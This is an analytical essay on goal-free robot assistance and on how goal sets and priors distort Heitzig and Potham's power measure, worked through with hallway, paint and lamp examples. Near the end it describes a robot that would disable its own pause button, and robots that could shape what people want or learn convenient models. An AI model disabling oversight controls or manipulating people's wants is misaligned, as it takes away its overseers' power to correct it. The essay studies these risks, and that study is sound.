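Researchers, including Vivek Myers and colleagues in 2024, have since developed goal-free assistance further. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies it to programming. The assistant learns to write the longest stretch of code that is sufficiently predictable to a language model, then leaves the next design decision to the programmer. It anticipates what the person will type without inferring their goal, so a robot can give up goal inference and still make some predictions. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) points out that earlier experiments, including those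 of Du and colleagues, involved one assistant and one user or treated bystanders as adversaries. They therefore provide little evidence about assistance in a kitchen that the person shares with a flatmate.

### Letting the person choose with a button

In the hallway, a robot that ignores the person's behaviour opens the wrong door more often. Suppose the seven goals are equally common and people step towards the room they want nine times in ten. A robot that opens the door they step towards is right 90 per cent of the time, while the counting robot, which always opens the kitchen door, is right 57 per cent of the time.

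Heitzig and Potham's answer is a labelled button or spoken command that lets the person choose the goal. It works only because the robot commits in advance to obeying it. Without that commitment, the robot would still open the kitchen door after the person pressed the workshop button, because the press would not change the number of goals behind either door.

Heitzig and Potham prove that, with a single, perfectly rational person, a robot that always takes its top-scoring action does at least as well by committing to its best plan as by staying uncommitted. It usually does better, because people can plan around a robot whose behaviour they know.

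A step towards a door can serve as the button if the robot commits to opening whichever door the person steps towards. People step towards the door they want nine times in ten, so each goal has a capability of 0.9. With a reliability exponent of 2 and no penalty for delay, the person has about 2.5 bits of power instead of 2. The robot now opens the same doors as the inferring robot, but it follows a rule that the person knows and can use deliberately, whereas the inferring robot acts on its own estimate of what the step means.

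With many goals and few buttons, the robot has to decide what each button should do. Heitzig and Potham suggest a variant of k-means clustering, a standard method for sorting items into groups. The robot picks one goal at random for each button and works out the best plan for it. It then assigns every goal to the button whose plan makes that goal most attainable and works out a new plan for each group. It repeats these last two steps until little changes. With two buttons and the starting goals soup and mended chair, this immediately gives one button for the kitchen and one for the workshop. If the robot starts with soup and bread and settles ties in favour of the first button, both buttons end up opening the kitchen. The labels also depend on the goal set, so no button will be labelled "find the cat" unless the designer listed that goal.

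Buttons and commands require effort from the person. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tells a robot they want oatmeal for breakfast. The robot still doesn't know whether to use milk or water, which toppings to prepare or what to do first. It could ask, but answering many questions is a burden, and some people can't easily speak or press buttons while they work. For them, a robot may be useful only if it can work out what they are doing.

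### Between counting and inferring

The middle course that Heitzig and Potham suggest in their August 2026 paper gives each goal in the power formula a weight p, which changes as the robot observes the person:

I = log₂ Σ p × C^ζ

In the hallway, doubling the weight of each workshop goal turns four against three into four against six, so the robot opens the workshop. (Rescaling the weights so that they sum to one affects both sides equally.)

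Heitzig and Potham leave open how the rates of learning and unlearning would work. One simple way to slow learning is to raise the strength of each piece of evidence to the power of the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. In the original example, a step towards the workshop was nine times as likely from someone who wanted a workshop goal. At a rate of 1, the robot multiplies the weight of each of the workshop's three goals by nine, so the workshop outweighs the kitchen by 27 to 4. At a rate of 0.1, it multiplies them by only 9^0.1, or about 1.25. The kitchen still has more weight after one step, 4 to 3.7, but less after two. At a rate of 0, the robot never learns, so it opens the kitchen every time.

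Unlearning protects against changes of mind and, to some extent, against missing goals. Suppose the robot allows a 10 per cent chance before each observation that the person has picked a new goal at random from the list. In the example with the cat, the probability of coffee then levels off at about 96 per cent, however long the search lasts, so a robot that waits for approval unless it is 99 per cent sure will keep waiting. If the person had really wanted coffee and then switched to soup, soup would become the most probable goal after three observations, instead of the eleven it would take without unlearning.

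A drawback of slower learning is that a robot can expect an observation to shift its beliefs in a particular direction. This cannot happen when the robot updates exactly by Bayes' rule, because its possible future beliefs then average out to its present ones. Suppose a goal really has a 20 per cent chance of being the right one, and an observation is nine times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other. A robot that learns at a rate of 0.5 will on average give the goal about 17 per cent afterwards. If the robot's score is weighted by these probabilities, it could therefore improve its score by choosing when to look, without making anything easier for the person.

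Heitzig and Potham also describe a way to combine the two approaches without mixing their formulas. The robot would infer what its user wants and help with it, but only through actions that do not reduce expected long-term human power. It could bake the bread it thinks the user wants, but it could not sell the workshop tools to pay for the flour if that would leave people with less power in the long run.

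Ghose and colleagues' system, from September 2026, instead tries to learn the goal as early as possible. It starts with a uniform prior over a finite list of goals that its designers supply, updates by Bayes' rule, and assumes that the person's goal stays fixed throughout the task. It also steers people towards "critical decision points", where people with different goals would do different things next. If the person might be making salad or stew, the robot fetches ingredients that both dishes need and leaves the next decision to the person. When they put the kale in the bowl instead of the pan, the robot infers that they want salad.

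In simulated cooking with 30 recipes, which took 18.7 steps on average, this robot and its partner needed 0.70 extra steps, while three other inference methods needed between 7.02 and 11.0 extra steps. Ghose and colleagues also tested a version that chose only actions compatible with many recipes. It predicted the recipe well but wasted steps because it avoided the specific actions needed to finish a dish. This resembles the counting robot's difficulty with anticipation, although compatibility with many recipes and power are different measures. The simulated cooks all wanted one of the 30 recipes and followed the sequences the designers had used to model them, so the experiment did not test how the robot handles a missing goal or a wrong model of the person. The tests with a physical robot were two case studies in which one of the researchers played the human partner.

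The system balances a preference for choices that reveal the person's goal against a preference for generally useful actions. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show why a robot should not pursue goal revelation alone. Suppose someone rewired a set of labelled buttons so that each produced the wrong dish. An observer who knew the wiring could still tell from the dish which button a person had pressed, and so what they wanted. Goal revelation would be as high as before, but nobody would get the dish they asked for.

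In Ghose and colleagues' robot, the evidence soon outweighs the uniform prior. In a robot that also unlearns, old evidence fades, so if the person in the hallway stands still for a while, the robot's belief drifts back to the prior. If the prior gives the seven outcomes equal weights, the probability of the workshop returns to 3/7 and the robot favours the kitchen again. If it gives the two rooms equal weights, the probability returns to 1/2 and the robot has no preference.

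## Can any prior over goals be neutral?

A designer who gives equal weight to the seven outcomes and one who gives equal weight to the two rooms could both claim to be impartial. Both would be following the principle of indifference, under which someone who has no reason to think one possibility more likely than another should give them the same probability.

Two centuries ago, Pierre-Simon Laplace used this idea to define probability as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of all cases, provided that we are equally undecided about each one. John Maynard Keynes named it the principle of indifference in 1921 and criticised it in the same book. It works well for a die, whose six faces differ only in their markings. But someone who divided the results into "six" and "not six" could also claim to have no reason to prefer either, and would give a six a probability of one half.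 We can show that this is wrong by pointing to the die's faces, but human goals have no comparable features to settle how we should divide them.

### Three colours of paint

Suppose the workshop contains red, white and blue paint, and the designer replaces "paint a shelf" with three goals, one for each colour. The person can surely attain any of them when the workshop is open, so the workshop now has five goals (2.32 bits) and the kitchen has four (2 bits). The counting robot therefore switches from unlocking the kitchen to unlocking the workshop, although nothing in the house has changed. A fixed-prior robot also switches, because the workshop's share of the probability rises from 3/7 to 5/9.

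A designer who prefers cooking could respond by listing tomato, lentil and onion soup separately, which puts the kitchen ahead by six to five. Keynes wanted to apply the principle only to possibilities that nobody can split further into possibilities of the same kind. Everyday goals offer no such stopping point, since even a red shelf can be matt or glossy. (In a finite world model the splitting stops at single states, but their number depends on how finely the designer describes the world.)

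Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a goal set can distort their measure of power if some goals come in many more variations than others, or are much broader. Their neutrality axiom does not prevent this, because it only concerns goals that are already on the list. An axiom that splitting a goal must leave power unchanged would contradict the existing axioms, which make every surely attainable goal add the same positive amount to the sum. Replacing the goal of a painted shelf with three goals, one for each colour, would therefore triple the contribution if all of these goals are surely attainable.

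The designer could instead give each colour a third of a goal's weight. But that requires deciding which goals are variations of one another, the kind of judgement equal weights were supposed to avoid. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham suggested that the goal set might be a partition, so that every course of events attains exactly one goal. A partition prevents the designer from counting both "a painted shelf" and "a red shelf". It doesn't settle how finely to divide the goals, because the lists with and without colours can both be partitions.

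Under the formula, splitting a goal adds power only if the person has enough control over the details. Suppose the paint tins have lost their labels, so a person who wants a red shelf gets one only a third of the time. With a reliability exponent of 2, the three colours then contribute 3 × (1/3)², or a third of what the single painted shelf contributed. A defender of the formula can say that three colours count for more because choosing a colour is a real freedom, but this does not justify the designer's decision to list the colours and not the soups, since choosing a soup is a real freedom too.

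### When the possibilities form a continuum

Joseph Bertrand published the best-known continuous version of the problem in 1889. He asked how likely a chord drawn at random in a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle.

The probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of the inscribed equilateral triangle depends on what we spread probability evenly over. If we choose the chord's two ends at random on the circumference, the probability is 1/3. With one corner of the triangle at the first end, the chord is long enough only if the second end falls on the opposite third of the circumference. If we instead choose the chord's distance from the centre, with every distance up to the radius equally likely, the probability is 1/2, because the chord must pass within half a radius of the centre. If we choose the chord's midpoint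 at random inside the circle, the probability is 1/4, because the midpoint must fall within a smaller circle that has a quarter of the area.

Goals that vary by degree cause the same problem. Suppose a person wants a square tabletop of toughened glass, which can't be cut to size. Its sides could be any length up to 2 metres. The robot can fetch only one of two crates, one with panes up to 1 metre wide and the other with larger panes. If every length is equally likely, each crate has a 1/2 probability of holding the right pane. If every area is equally likely, the crate of larger panes has a 3/4 probability, because the area could be anything up to 4 square metres and the smaller panes only go up to 1 square metre.

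Heitzig and Potham's finite models do not avoid this, because somebody has to choose the list. Listing 20 lengths at steps of 10 centimetres gives ten goals for each crate, while listing 20 areas at steps of 0.2 square metres gives five for the crate of smaller panes and fifteen for the crate of larger ones.

### Looking for a symmetry

In 1973 the physicist E. T. Jaynes argued that Bertrand's problem has a single answer. The problem doesn't specify the circle's size or position, so the answer should stay the same if the circle is enlarged or moved slightly. Only the answer 1/2 meets this requirement, and it also matched the results when Jaynes threw straws onto a circle on the floor. His general method is to find the changes that leave a problem the same, then choose the prior that stays the same under those changes.

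One might argue that the prior over the glass's size should not depend on whether we measure in metres or feet. This leads to a prior in which each doubling of the length is equally likely, and it gives the same answer for lengths and areas. But it needs a smallest size, because there are infinitely many halvings between 1 metre and zero. If the smallest tabletop anyone could want is 25 centimetres wide, the smaller crate has a probability of 2/3. If it is 1 millimetre wide, the probability is 91 per cent. We can rule out a 1-millimetre tabletop only because we know something about what people want.

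Most goals lack even this much symmetry. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues discuss software agents that teach themselves skills and label them arbitrarily. Swapping two labels changes nothing important, so equal probabilities for all labels reflect a real symmetry. A person's goals have content, so swapping "soup" with "mended chair" would bring a chair to someone who ordered soup. Requiring the prior to stay the same under every reordering of the list would give equal weights to seven goals on one list and to nine on another, but it would not determine which list to use.

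### Priors computed from a model of the data

The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a prior in 1946 that does not depend on whether we describe a tabletop by length or by area. It weights each value θ by the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the expected data distinguish θ from nearby values:

p(θ) ∝ √I(θ)

The rule needs a model of how the data depend on θ. If the person will use their hands to show the robot the width they want, and the robot typically misjudges it by 10 per cent, the Fisher information is proportional to 1/θ² and the prior to 1/θ. With widths between 25 centimetres and 2 metres, the smaller crate has a probability of 67 per cent. If the person will use a tape measure instead, with the same typical error at every width, the information is constant, the prior is flat in length, and the smaller crate's probability falls to 43 per cent.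 Handing over a tape measure would therefore change which crate the robot fetches first, before it has learned anything about the table.

José-Miguel Bernardo's 1979 reference prior extends the idea beyond such simple cases. It is the prior under which an observer would expect to learn the most from a long series of observations, and for a single continuous quantity it usually agrees with Jeffreys's. On a finite list of goals that all lead to different behaviour, enough observations would identify the goal completely. The amount learned would then equal the observer's initial uncertainty, which is greatest when all goals start with equal probabilities. The reference prior is therefore uniform in this case, and it changes with the list as before.

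Several goals can lead to the same behaviour, which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call goal-policy aliasing. They prove that an observer learns exactly as much about the goal as about the group of goals that share its behaviour. If a hundred goals produce only two observable behaviours, the observer can learn at most one bit. In the hallway, a robot that sees only which door people walk to can distinguish two groups of goals. A reference prior would give each room a probability of 1/2 and leave open how to divide that probability among the room's outcomes. Listing the shelf in three colours would not change the probability of either room.

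However, this protection depends on what the observer can see. If each room has a camera, all the outcomes become distinguishable. The workshop's probability then drops to 3/7, or rises to 5/9 if the list includes the colours, even though the cameras don't change what people want.

A robot that plans for many goals already has the model of data that these methods need, in its goal-conditioned human policy. The cooking robot of Ghose and colleagues has a detailed one, with a "policy bank" for every goal that stores different ways a person might pursue that goal. But people act differently in different kitchens and beside different robots, so a prior computed from such a model would depend on the environment and on the robot's own behavior.

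Suppose the robot often blocks the way to the workshop, so that half of the people who want to go there end up in the kitchen, while everyone who wants the kitchen gets there. If the robot makes only one observation, the prior from which it would expect to learn most gives the workshop a probability of 40 per cent instead of 50. By blocking people, the robot would have reduced the weight of everything they could do in the workshop. With Bernardo's long series of observations, the prior would return to 50 per cent, unless the robot blocked the workshop so thoroughly that everyone behaved alike. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues rule out such effects by assuming that the observer's prior is fixed before the interaction and does not depend on the robot's policy. A designer who wants this protection cannot let the robot recompute a reference prior for each plan it considers.

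### Maximum entropy and simplicity

Jaynes also championed maximum entropy, which selects the distribution with the greatest average uncertainty among those that agree with the known facts. If we know only the list of goals, this is the uniform distribution. If we also know from a survey that 70 per cent of people in the hallway want a workshop outcome, each of the three workshop goals gets 23.3 per cent and each of the four kitchen goals gets 7.5 per cent.

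The survey stops the paint colours from changing the balance between the rooms, but not within the workshop. Once the designer lists the colours separately, each of the five workshop goals gets 14 per cent, so a shelf in some colour gets 42 per cent in total instead of 23.3. A robot choosing between fetching paint for the shelf and glue for the chair now favours the paint by three to one. The designer would need a further survey for each such choice. Heitzig and Potham hope to derive goal sets from what language models have learned about human goals in general, which might supply many of the facts such surveys would provide. But a prior built on those facts would be informative, and a critic could reasonably ask whether the information was right.

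Simplicity priors, which go back to Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s, give each possibility a weight of 2^−L, where L is the length in bits of its shortest description. They handle the paint example better. If naming one of four colours takes 2 more bits, each coloured shelf gets a quarter of the weight of "a painted shelf", and replacing that goal with three coloured ones reduces the workshop's total slightly. Longer descriptions always get less weight, so a designer can't inflate a goal by splitting it into finer variants.

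However, the length of a description depends on the language. For any two general-purpose programming languages, the shortest descriptions of a goal differ by at most a fixed number of bits, because a program in one can include a translator for the other. Enough evidence eventually outweighs this difference if the robot keeps learning, but a robot that never updates keeps it forever, and a difference of 10 bits changes a goal's relative weight by a factor of 1,024. There is also no general procedure for finding the shortest description. Nor do short descriptions necessarily belong to important goals, since "everything is on fire" is shorter than "fish soup the way my grandmother made it".

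### Infinitely many goals

An infinite numbered list of goals also has no uniform distribution. The probabilities would add up to infinity if every goal had the same positive probability, and to zero if every goal had probability zero. Statisticians sometimes use a flat prior that doesn't sum to one, because updating on data can turn it into a proper distribution, but a robot that never updates can't do this.

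Counting goals also causes problems. Suppose the workshop has a pencil and the designer treats every possible written message as a goal. There are 26¹⁰ strings of ten letters, so these alone would give the person about 47 bits of power, compared with 2 bits for the kitchen, and the robot would hand out pencils before food. A penalty for delay helps only if it is severe. If each letter takes one step, the messages with n letters together contribute 26ⁿ × γ^(ζn) to the sum. With γ = 0.99 and ζ = 2, this contribution grows by a factor of about 25 with each letter. With the same ζ, the sum is finite only if γ is below about 0.2. The designer can limit the length of the messages, but each further letter allowed adds almost 5 bits.

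One option is to give later goals on the list smaller and smaller weights. The prior then depends on the order of the list, and simplicity priors are one attempt to find an order that doesn't look arbitrary.

### Using several priors at once

A designer who cannot choose between priors might keep all the plausible ones. A common cautious rule is to evaluate each action under every prior and choose the action with the best worst case. In the hallway, the set might contain three priors, one with equal weights on seven outcomes, one with equal weights on nine outcomes and one with equal weights on two rooms. The worst-case probability that the person finds the right door open is 44 per cent if the robot opens the kitchen and 43 per cent if it opens the workshop.

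The robot can do better by tossing a coin, which gives the person a 50 per cent chance of achieving their goal under every prior. But this scores poorly on Heitzig and Potham's measure. Each of the original seven goals has a capability of 0.5, so with an exponent of 2 the person has 0.81 bits of power, compared with 2 bits when the kitchen is open. A rule that is cautious about priors can therefore lead the robot to act in the kind of unreliable way that the power measure is meant to discourage.

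The set of priors is more useful when the person can signal what they want. Suppose the robot commits to opening whichever door the person steps towards, and people step towards the right one nine times in ten. The robot then has a 90 per cent chance of opening the right door under all three priors, so the designer doesn't have to choose between them. The choice matters when the robot has to favour some goals over others and the person cannot tell it which.

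In those cases someone also has to decide which priors belong in the set. If it includes every possible prior, each door has a worst case of zero, and the rule cannot choose between them without the coin. The principle of indifference gives no reason for excluding the priors that a narrower set would leave out.

### Scoring people's power and predicting their behaviour

Heitzig and Potham's robot uses equal weights both to score a person's power and to predict behaviour. Equal weights are easier to defend in scoring than in prediction. In the 2025 paper, the robot predicts everyone's behaviour, including that of the person whose power it scores, because that person's next move affects the next state.

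In scoring, a designer can use flat weights as a way of refusing to rank people's goals. If the designer lists the shelf in three colours, the score implies that the choice between red and blue matters as much as the choice between soup and bread. Many people would reject this judgement, and economists who study how to count similar options have proposed alternatives, but no survey of what people want could prove it false.

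A flat average over a list of goals can predict another person's behaviour wrongly. Suppose the person's flatmate wants a workshop outcome only one time in twenty, and the workshop has a single bench, so only one of them can work there. With the nine-goal list, a flat average predicts that the flatmate will occupy the bench 5/9 of the time. Each of the person's five workshop goals then has a capability of 4/9, and with an exponent of 2 they contribute about 0.99 in total. The four kitchen goals are certain to be achievable and contribute 4, so the robot opens the kitchen. With the true frequency, each workshop goal has a capability of 0.95, the five contribute about 4.5, and the robot opens the workshop. Adding the list of paint colours made the forecast worse, but with the original seven goals the robot would still have expected to find the flatmate at the bench 3/7 of the time, which is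 far too often.

The best reply is that a flat forecast is hard to corrupt. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate world models, particularly in the part that describes human behaviour. If a robot scores higher when people seem to want things that are easy to provide, a learned forecast may drift toward predicting those wants. The robot might also influence what people want, which would then confirm its forecast. A uniform draw from a fixed list is immune to both problems. It also keeps the robot from forming beliefs about people's actual goals, which the proposal set out to avoid.

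This is a good argument for a fixed forecast, but the forecast doesn't have to be flat. A designer could measure how often people want each thing and fix the numbers before switching the robot on. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues allow their observer's prior to be such an empirical frequency. The numbers would go out of date, but the robot couldn't manipulate them, and they would start out much closer to the truth than 5/9.

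In 2025, Heitzig and Potham also defended uniform draws over goals as a way to make the robot easier to correct, but using such draws to predict behaviour can have the opposite effect. In an example from the 2026 paper, a robot decides whether to leave its own pause and destroy buttons working. The paper takes as given how likely the person is to pause the robot whenever they can. In one simulated case, the person's baseline power is 100 while the robot is active and 90 while it is paused, and the robot leaves the pause button enabled only if the probability of a pause is below about 1 in 11. The person's possible goals are the four combinations of pausing the robot or not and destroying it or not. If the robot predicted the person's behaviour from a uniform draw over these four goals, it would put the probability of a pause at 1 in 2 and disable the button.

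## Can the goal set be read off the robot's model of the world?

The paint colours caused trouble because a designer had decided to list them. In an appendix to their 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham propose using a fixed rule to compute the goal set from the states in the robot's world model, because a designer can get a separate goal set wrong and someone else can manipulate it. Nobody would have to write a list of things people want, and the robot needs those states anyway to predict what will happen.

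Several rules could derive the goal set from the robot's model of the world. They give different results for how much power a person has, and they all depend on how the model divides the world into states.

### Every state as a goal

The appendix makes each single state a goal. This is easiest to compute when the model is a tree, so that only one route leads to each state. Heitzig and Potham also assume that someone heading for a distant state acts, at each step, as if they only wanted the next state on the way. The robot can then calculate power without going through the goals one at a time:

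2^I(s) = 1 + γ^ζ × Σ Pr(s′)^ζ × 2^I(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and Pr(s′) is the probability that a person who tries to get to s′ succeeds. The quantity 2^I is the sum inside the power formula and can be read as the effective number of goals within reach. The 1 stands for the current state, which the person has already reached. Every later state is reached through exactly one of the next states, so the formula can add up the next states' totals, each reduced for one more step of delay and one more chance of error.

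Suppose a person turns left or right twice, which gives one starting state, two middle states and four final states. With γ = 0.9 and ζ = 2, the factor γ^ζ is 0.81. If the person never takes a wrong turn, the calculation works backwards as follows:

- Each final state has a total of 1, or 0 bits.
- Each middle state has 1 + 0.81 × (1 + 1) = 2.62, or 1.39 bits.
- The starting state has 1 + 0.81 × (2.62 + 2.62) = 5.24, or 2.39 bits.

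Adding the seven squared capabilities directly gives the same result, 1 + 2 × 0.9² + 4 × 0.81² = 5.24. If the person takes a wrong turn one time in ten, the starting state has only 2.01 bits.

Ten such turns in a row produce 2,047 states. The shortcut formula needs one number for each state, while a table of capabilities for every pair of state and goal would have about 4 million entries.

In the hallway example, the new rule adds goals that no designer would list. With the kitchen open, the person can attain the four dishes, "standing in the hallway", and "standing in the kitchen with nothing made yet". Ignoring delay, that makes six goals, compared with five for the other option, so the kitchen's lead is 0.26 bits instead of 0.42.

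The rule also counts states that the person will pass through whatever they do. With γ = 0.99 and ζ = 2, someone on a fairground ride with ten stages and no way to get off has 3.3 bits of power, while someone who can choose any of seven final outcomes in a single step has only 2.97 bits. Capability is high even for goals that would be met anyway. A short list of goals limits the resulting error, but here every stage of the ride adds another goal. If the model records the ride in half-stages, with the discount adjusted so that the total delay stays the same, the passenger's power rises to 4.25 bits.

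In most world models, several routes can lead to the same state. For these models, Heitzig and Potham keep the formula but treat each goal as a finite continuation, a particular sequence of states starting from the present one. The same room then counts once for every route to it.

Counting continuations can mislead the robot. Suppose the kitchen is already open, and the robot can unlock either the workshop or a second door into the kitchen. The model has a state for the hallway and for each doorway, room and finished item. If the robot ignores delay, it counts 13 continuations for the person with the second kitchen door unlocked and 12 with the workshop unlocked, so it unlocks another door to a room the person could already enter. If it counted distinct states instead, it would unlock the workshop, which gives the person 12 states rather than 8.

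### Dividing up the final states

A designer can leave out intermediate stages by building goals only from final states, using the kind of partition that Heitzig and Potham suggested in 2025. With k goals and ζ = 2, the power of a person who makes a single choice then ranges from −log₂ k to log₂ k, or from −2.81 to 2.81 bits for seven outcomes. The passenger on the ride, who can reach only one ending, has 0 bits of power before discounting, however many stages the model records.

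But the states do not determine the partition. There are 877 ways to partition seven outcomes, ranging from making each outcome its own goal to treating all seven as a single goal, in which case everyone always has 0 bits. If a designer groups the four dishes as "something to eat" but keeps the three workshop outcomes separate, the workshop scores higher, with three goals to one. Making each state its own goal avoids such grouping, but the result then depends directly on how many final states the model distinguishes.

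### Does every state need a goal?

Goals built only from final states violate coverage, Heitzig and Potham's requirement that every state belong to at least one goal. A person still in the hallway has not reached a final state, so no goal includes their current state. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this violation when they compare their measure with empowerment, and their menu example also violates coverage.

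A goal for the present state would add 1 to the sum for every menu, so the best menu would still have about six options. But the amount of power would change. Under coverage, some goal always has a capability of 1, so power can never be negative. The 41-option menu, which scored slightly below zero, would score 1 bit.

Heitzig and Potham's symmetry argument for ζ = 2 therefore conflicts with their own coverage requirement. They argued that pure chance should score as far below zero as full control scores above it. With four outcomes and an extra goal for the present state, scores at ζ = 2 range from 0.32 to 2.32 bits, and no other exponent would centre the range on zero. A designer who insists on coverage needs another argument for ζ = 2.

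They need coverage for the proof of the power formula, specifically for additivity, the axiom that power over two unrelated parts of life must add up. Suppose a person could attain no goal that concerns the radio. They could then attain no combined goal of a dish and a station either. Additivity would require

power over nothing = power over nothing + power over dishes

If the power over nothing is an ordinary number, the power over dishes must be zero, however many dishes there are. Coverage excludes this case, because something is always attainable. (A footnote in the paper blames the axiom about delay, but this is the step that fails.)

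The equation also holds if power over nothing is minus infinity, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues accept that value. They drop coverage because they want to know how much an observer can learn about a person's goal by watching events. Every course of events would satisfy a goal that already holds at the start. Their main result also needs goals that never overlap, so if one goal already held, no course of events could satisfy any other. They therefore assume the opposite of coverage, that no goal has been attained when the observation begins. If the person can attain none of the goals, power falls to minus infinity, and their lower bound on what the observer learns is zero.

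A robot that acts on the measure can't drop coverage so easily. At the middling setting for inequality, Heitzig and Potham's robot takes one divided by each person's effective number of attainable goals, adds these fractions up, and tries to keep the total small. A person with no attainable goal makes the total infinite. While that person's situation lasts, nothing the robot does for anyone else lowers the total, so it has no reason to open a door for the flatmate. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham gave this infinity as their reason for requiring every course of events to attain some goal. Coverage prevents the infinity, but it also means that a prisoner in an empty cell counts as attaining a goal just by being there.

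### Every set of outcomes as a goal

Since a goal is a set of states, a designer could avoid choosing among the sets by including all of them. With n outcomes there are 2ⁿ sets. The person can surely attain any set that contains at least one outcome within reach, because they can bring about that outcome. If k outcomes are within reach, the number of attainable goals is

2ⁿ − 2^(n−k)

The subtracted term counts the sets containing only unreachable outcomes, including the empty set. In the hallway n is 7, so the kitchen gives 128 − 8 = 120 attainable goals and the workshop gives 128 − 16 = 112. The kitchen still scores higher, but by only 0.10 bits.

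| Outcomes within reach | One goal per outcome (bits) | Every set a goal (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 6.58 |
| 3 (workshop) | 1.58 | 6.81 |
| 4 (kitchen) | 2 | 6.91 |
| 7 | 2.81 | 6.99 |

A person who gets soup whatever they do has 6 bits, because half of all sets contain soup, including goals such as "soup or a mended chair" and "anything except coffee". Making the other six outcomes reachable adds less than 1 bit in total. The robot therefore opens the kitchen less often. With β_r = 5, it does so 59 per cent of the time, down from 81 per cent when each outcome was a goal.

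A more detailed model makes this worse. Suppose each of the seven outcomes comes in ten versions that the person can choose between, so that the kitchen gives access to 40 of 70 states and the workshop to 30. The gap between the rooms is still 0.42 bits with one goal per state, but with every set of states as a goal it is about a billionth of a bit, which is too small to guide the robot's choice.

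Including every set doesn't stop the paint colours from affecting the robot either. With nine outcomes, the workshop is ahead by 496 goals to 480. A designer could restore some of the difference by including only small sets, such as pairs of outcomes (the original kitchen is ahead by 18 pairs to 15), but would then have to choose the size.

### Goals about whole histories

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues handle wishes such as never entering a certain room by defining a goal as a set of histories, which are complete sequences of states over a fixed period. They count such a goal as attained at the certificate time, the first moment at which the events so far guarantee that the history belongs to the set. For "reach the kitchen", this is the moment of arrival. For "never enter the room", it is the end of the period, because until then the person might still go in. Capability is the probability of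 satisfying the goal, discounted for the time until satisfaction is certain.

The discount therefore lowers capability more for wishes to avoid something than for wishes to reach something. If γ = 0.9 and the period lasts ten steps, a person who is sure to reach the kitchen in two steps has a capability of 0.81, while one who is sure to stay out of the room for all ten has only 0.35. With ζ = 2, the kitchen goal contributes more than five times as much to power as the avoidance goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues set γ to 1 in all their worked examples, which removes this difference.

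Adding a record of past events to each state converts these goals into sets of states and turns the model into a tree. It also requires deciding whether to consider only the histories that the robot's model allows or every sequence of states one could write down. Suppose a builder bricks up the room's only door at the third step. If the robot considers only the allowed histories, the person attains the goal of staying out as soon as the door is bricked up. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues consider every sequence, including those in which the person walks through the bricks, so the goal stays uncertain until the tenth step. With γ = 1, both choices give the same capability.

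History goals can express more of what people want, but there is no rule for choosing which ones to include. If a model has ten states and any state can follow any state, including itself, there are 1,000 possible histories over three steps and 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sets of histories. Including every set would make almost every extra option worthless, as happened with outcomes. Making each individual history a goal brings back the problem of the second kitchen door.

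Ruiz-Serra and colleagues start from a list of targets instead. To stop the goals from overlapping, they count a goal as attained only if its target is the first one the person reaches. Under this rule, someone who wants bread fails if they make coffee while the dough rises. They present the rule as a device for their proofs and do not claim that people care about the order.

### What happens when the model gains detail?

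In 2025, Heitzig and Potham rejected the idea of treating single final states as goals. They thought such goals were too specific for complex environments and that the goal set "would not behave well under world model refinements", which describe the same world in finer detail. The 2026 appendix nevertheless proposes single-state goals, without returning to this objection.

The objection is a good one. Suppose a robot can open either a cupboard, which lets a person reach any of three outcomes in one step, or a cellar, which lets them reach any of four in two steps. With γ = 0.9 and ζ = 2, the single-state formula gives an effective 3.43 goals for the cupboard and 4.43 for the cellar, so the robot favours the cellar.

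Now an engineer adds to the model a faulty lamp that is on or off at random at each step. Every later state splits into two versions, and a person who heads for the original state ends up in each version half the time. Together, the two versions contribute 2 × (1/2)² = 1/2 of what the original state did. This halving happens at every step, so it reduces the total more for the cellar, which is farther away. The totals become 2.22 for the cupboard and 2.06 for the cellar, so the lamp makes the robot favour the cupboard even though nobody cares about the lamp. With ten such lamps, each step into the future would shrink the total by a factor of 1,024, and the robot would hardly distinguish between any two actions.

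At ζ = 1 the faulty lamp would have no effect, because the two halves would add up to the original state's contribution. But the reliability axiom rules out ζ = 1, and a lamp with a working switch would still distort the result. The person could choose either version of each state, so every step would double the count, which favours whatever is further away.

Goals defined as broader sets of states avoid both problems. The goal "bread on the table" includes states with the lamp on and off, so adding the lamp to the model doesn't change the capability for that goal. But someone has to decide that the lamp doesn't matter for bread. Heitzig and Potham made such a decision in their 2025 gridworld test. The goals were the open cells of a small maze, and each specified where the person should stand, but not where the robot was or whether the door was unlocked.

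Ruiz-Serra and colleagues observe that human goals are few and coarse compared with the states of the world, and use this to criticise empowerment. People care whether a room is clean rather than where each dust particle lies. In their example, a person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. The robot can either help with the goals or give the person control of seven switches unrelated to them. Empowerment is 9 bits with the switches and 3.7 bits with the help, so a robot that maximises empowerment offers the switches. Heitzig and Potham's measure, applied to the four goals, is higher with the help, because the switches leave the person with zero capability for every goal.

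This advantage disappears if the goals come from the states, because each sequence of switch settings then becomes a goal. Without a discount, the single-state formula gives 9.2 bits with the switches and 4 bits with the help, assuming that the interaction ends once the person reaches one of the four goals. Heitzig and Potham's 2026 paper supports this with a proof that power is never lower than empowerment if each final state is a goal, ζ is 1, and a perfectly rational person makes a single choice. A measure that counts every state as a goal rewards control over details nobody cares about, which was the main complaint against empowerment.

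The best argument for state-based goals is that nobody chose the states in order to favour particular goals. Engineers judge a world model by its predictions. State-based goals are also much harder to tamper with than a written list, because someone who wanted the workshop to count for more would have to distort the model the robot uses for everything else, and colleagues might notice.

However, a model needs more detail to predict some things well than others. It may need fifty states to follow a loaf from flour to crust, but only two, broken and mended, for a chair. Under the single-state rule, the goal set would then contain many more baking goals than carpentry goals, although the engineers had no opinion about either. The engineers could merge the stages of the dough into one state, but the robot would predict the baking less well, and they would need some view of which stages people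 care about.

Heitzig and Potham hope to derive goal sets from language models. Such sets might distinguish soup from bread and ignore the dust, because people write about soup and bread. But the sets would then depend on what people write about, which includes many things that hardly anyone tries to bring about.

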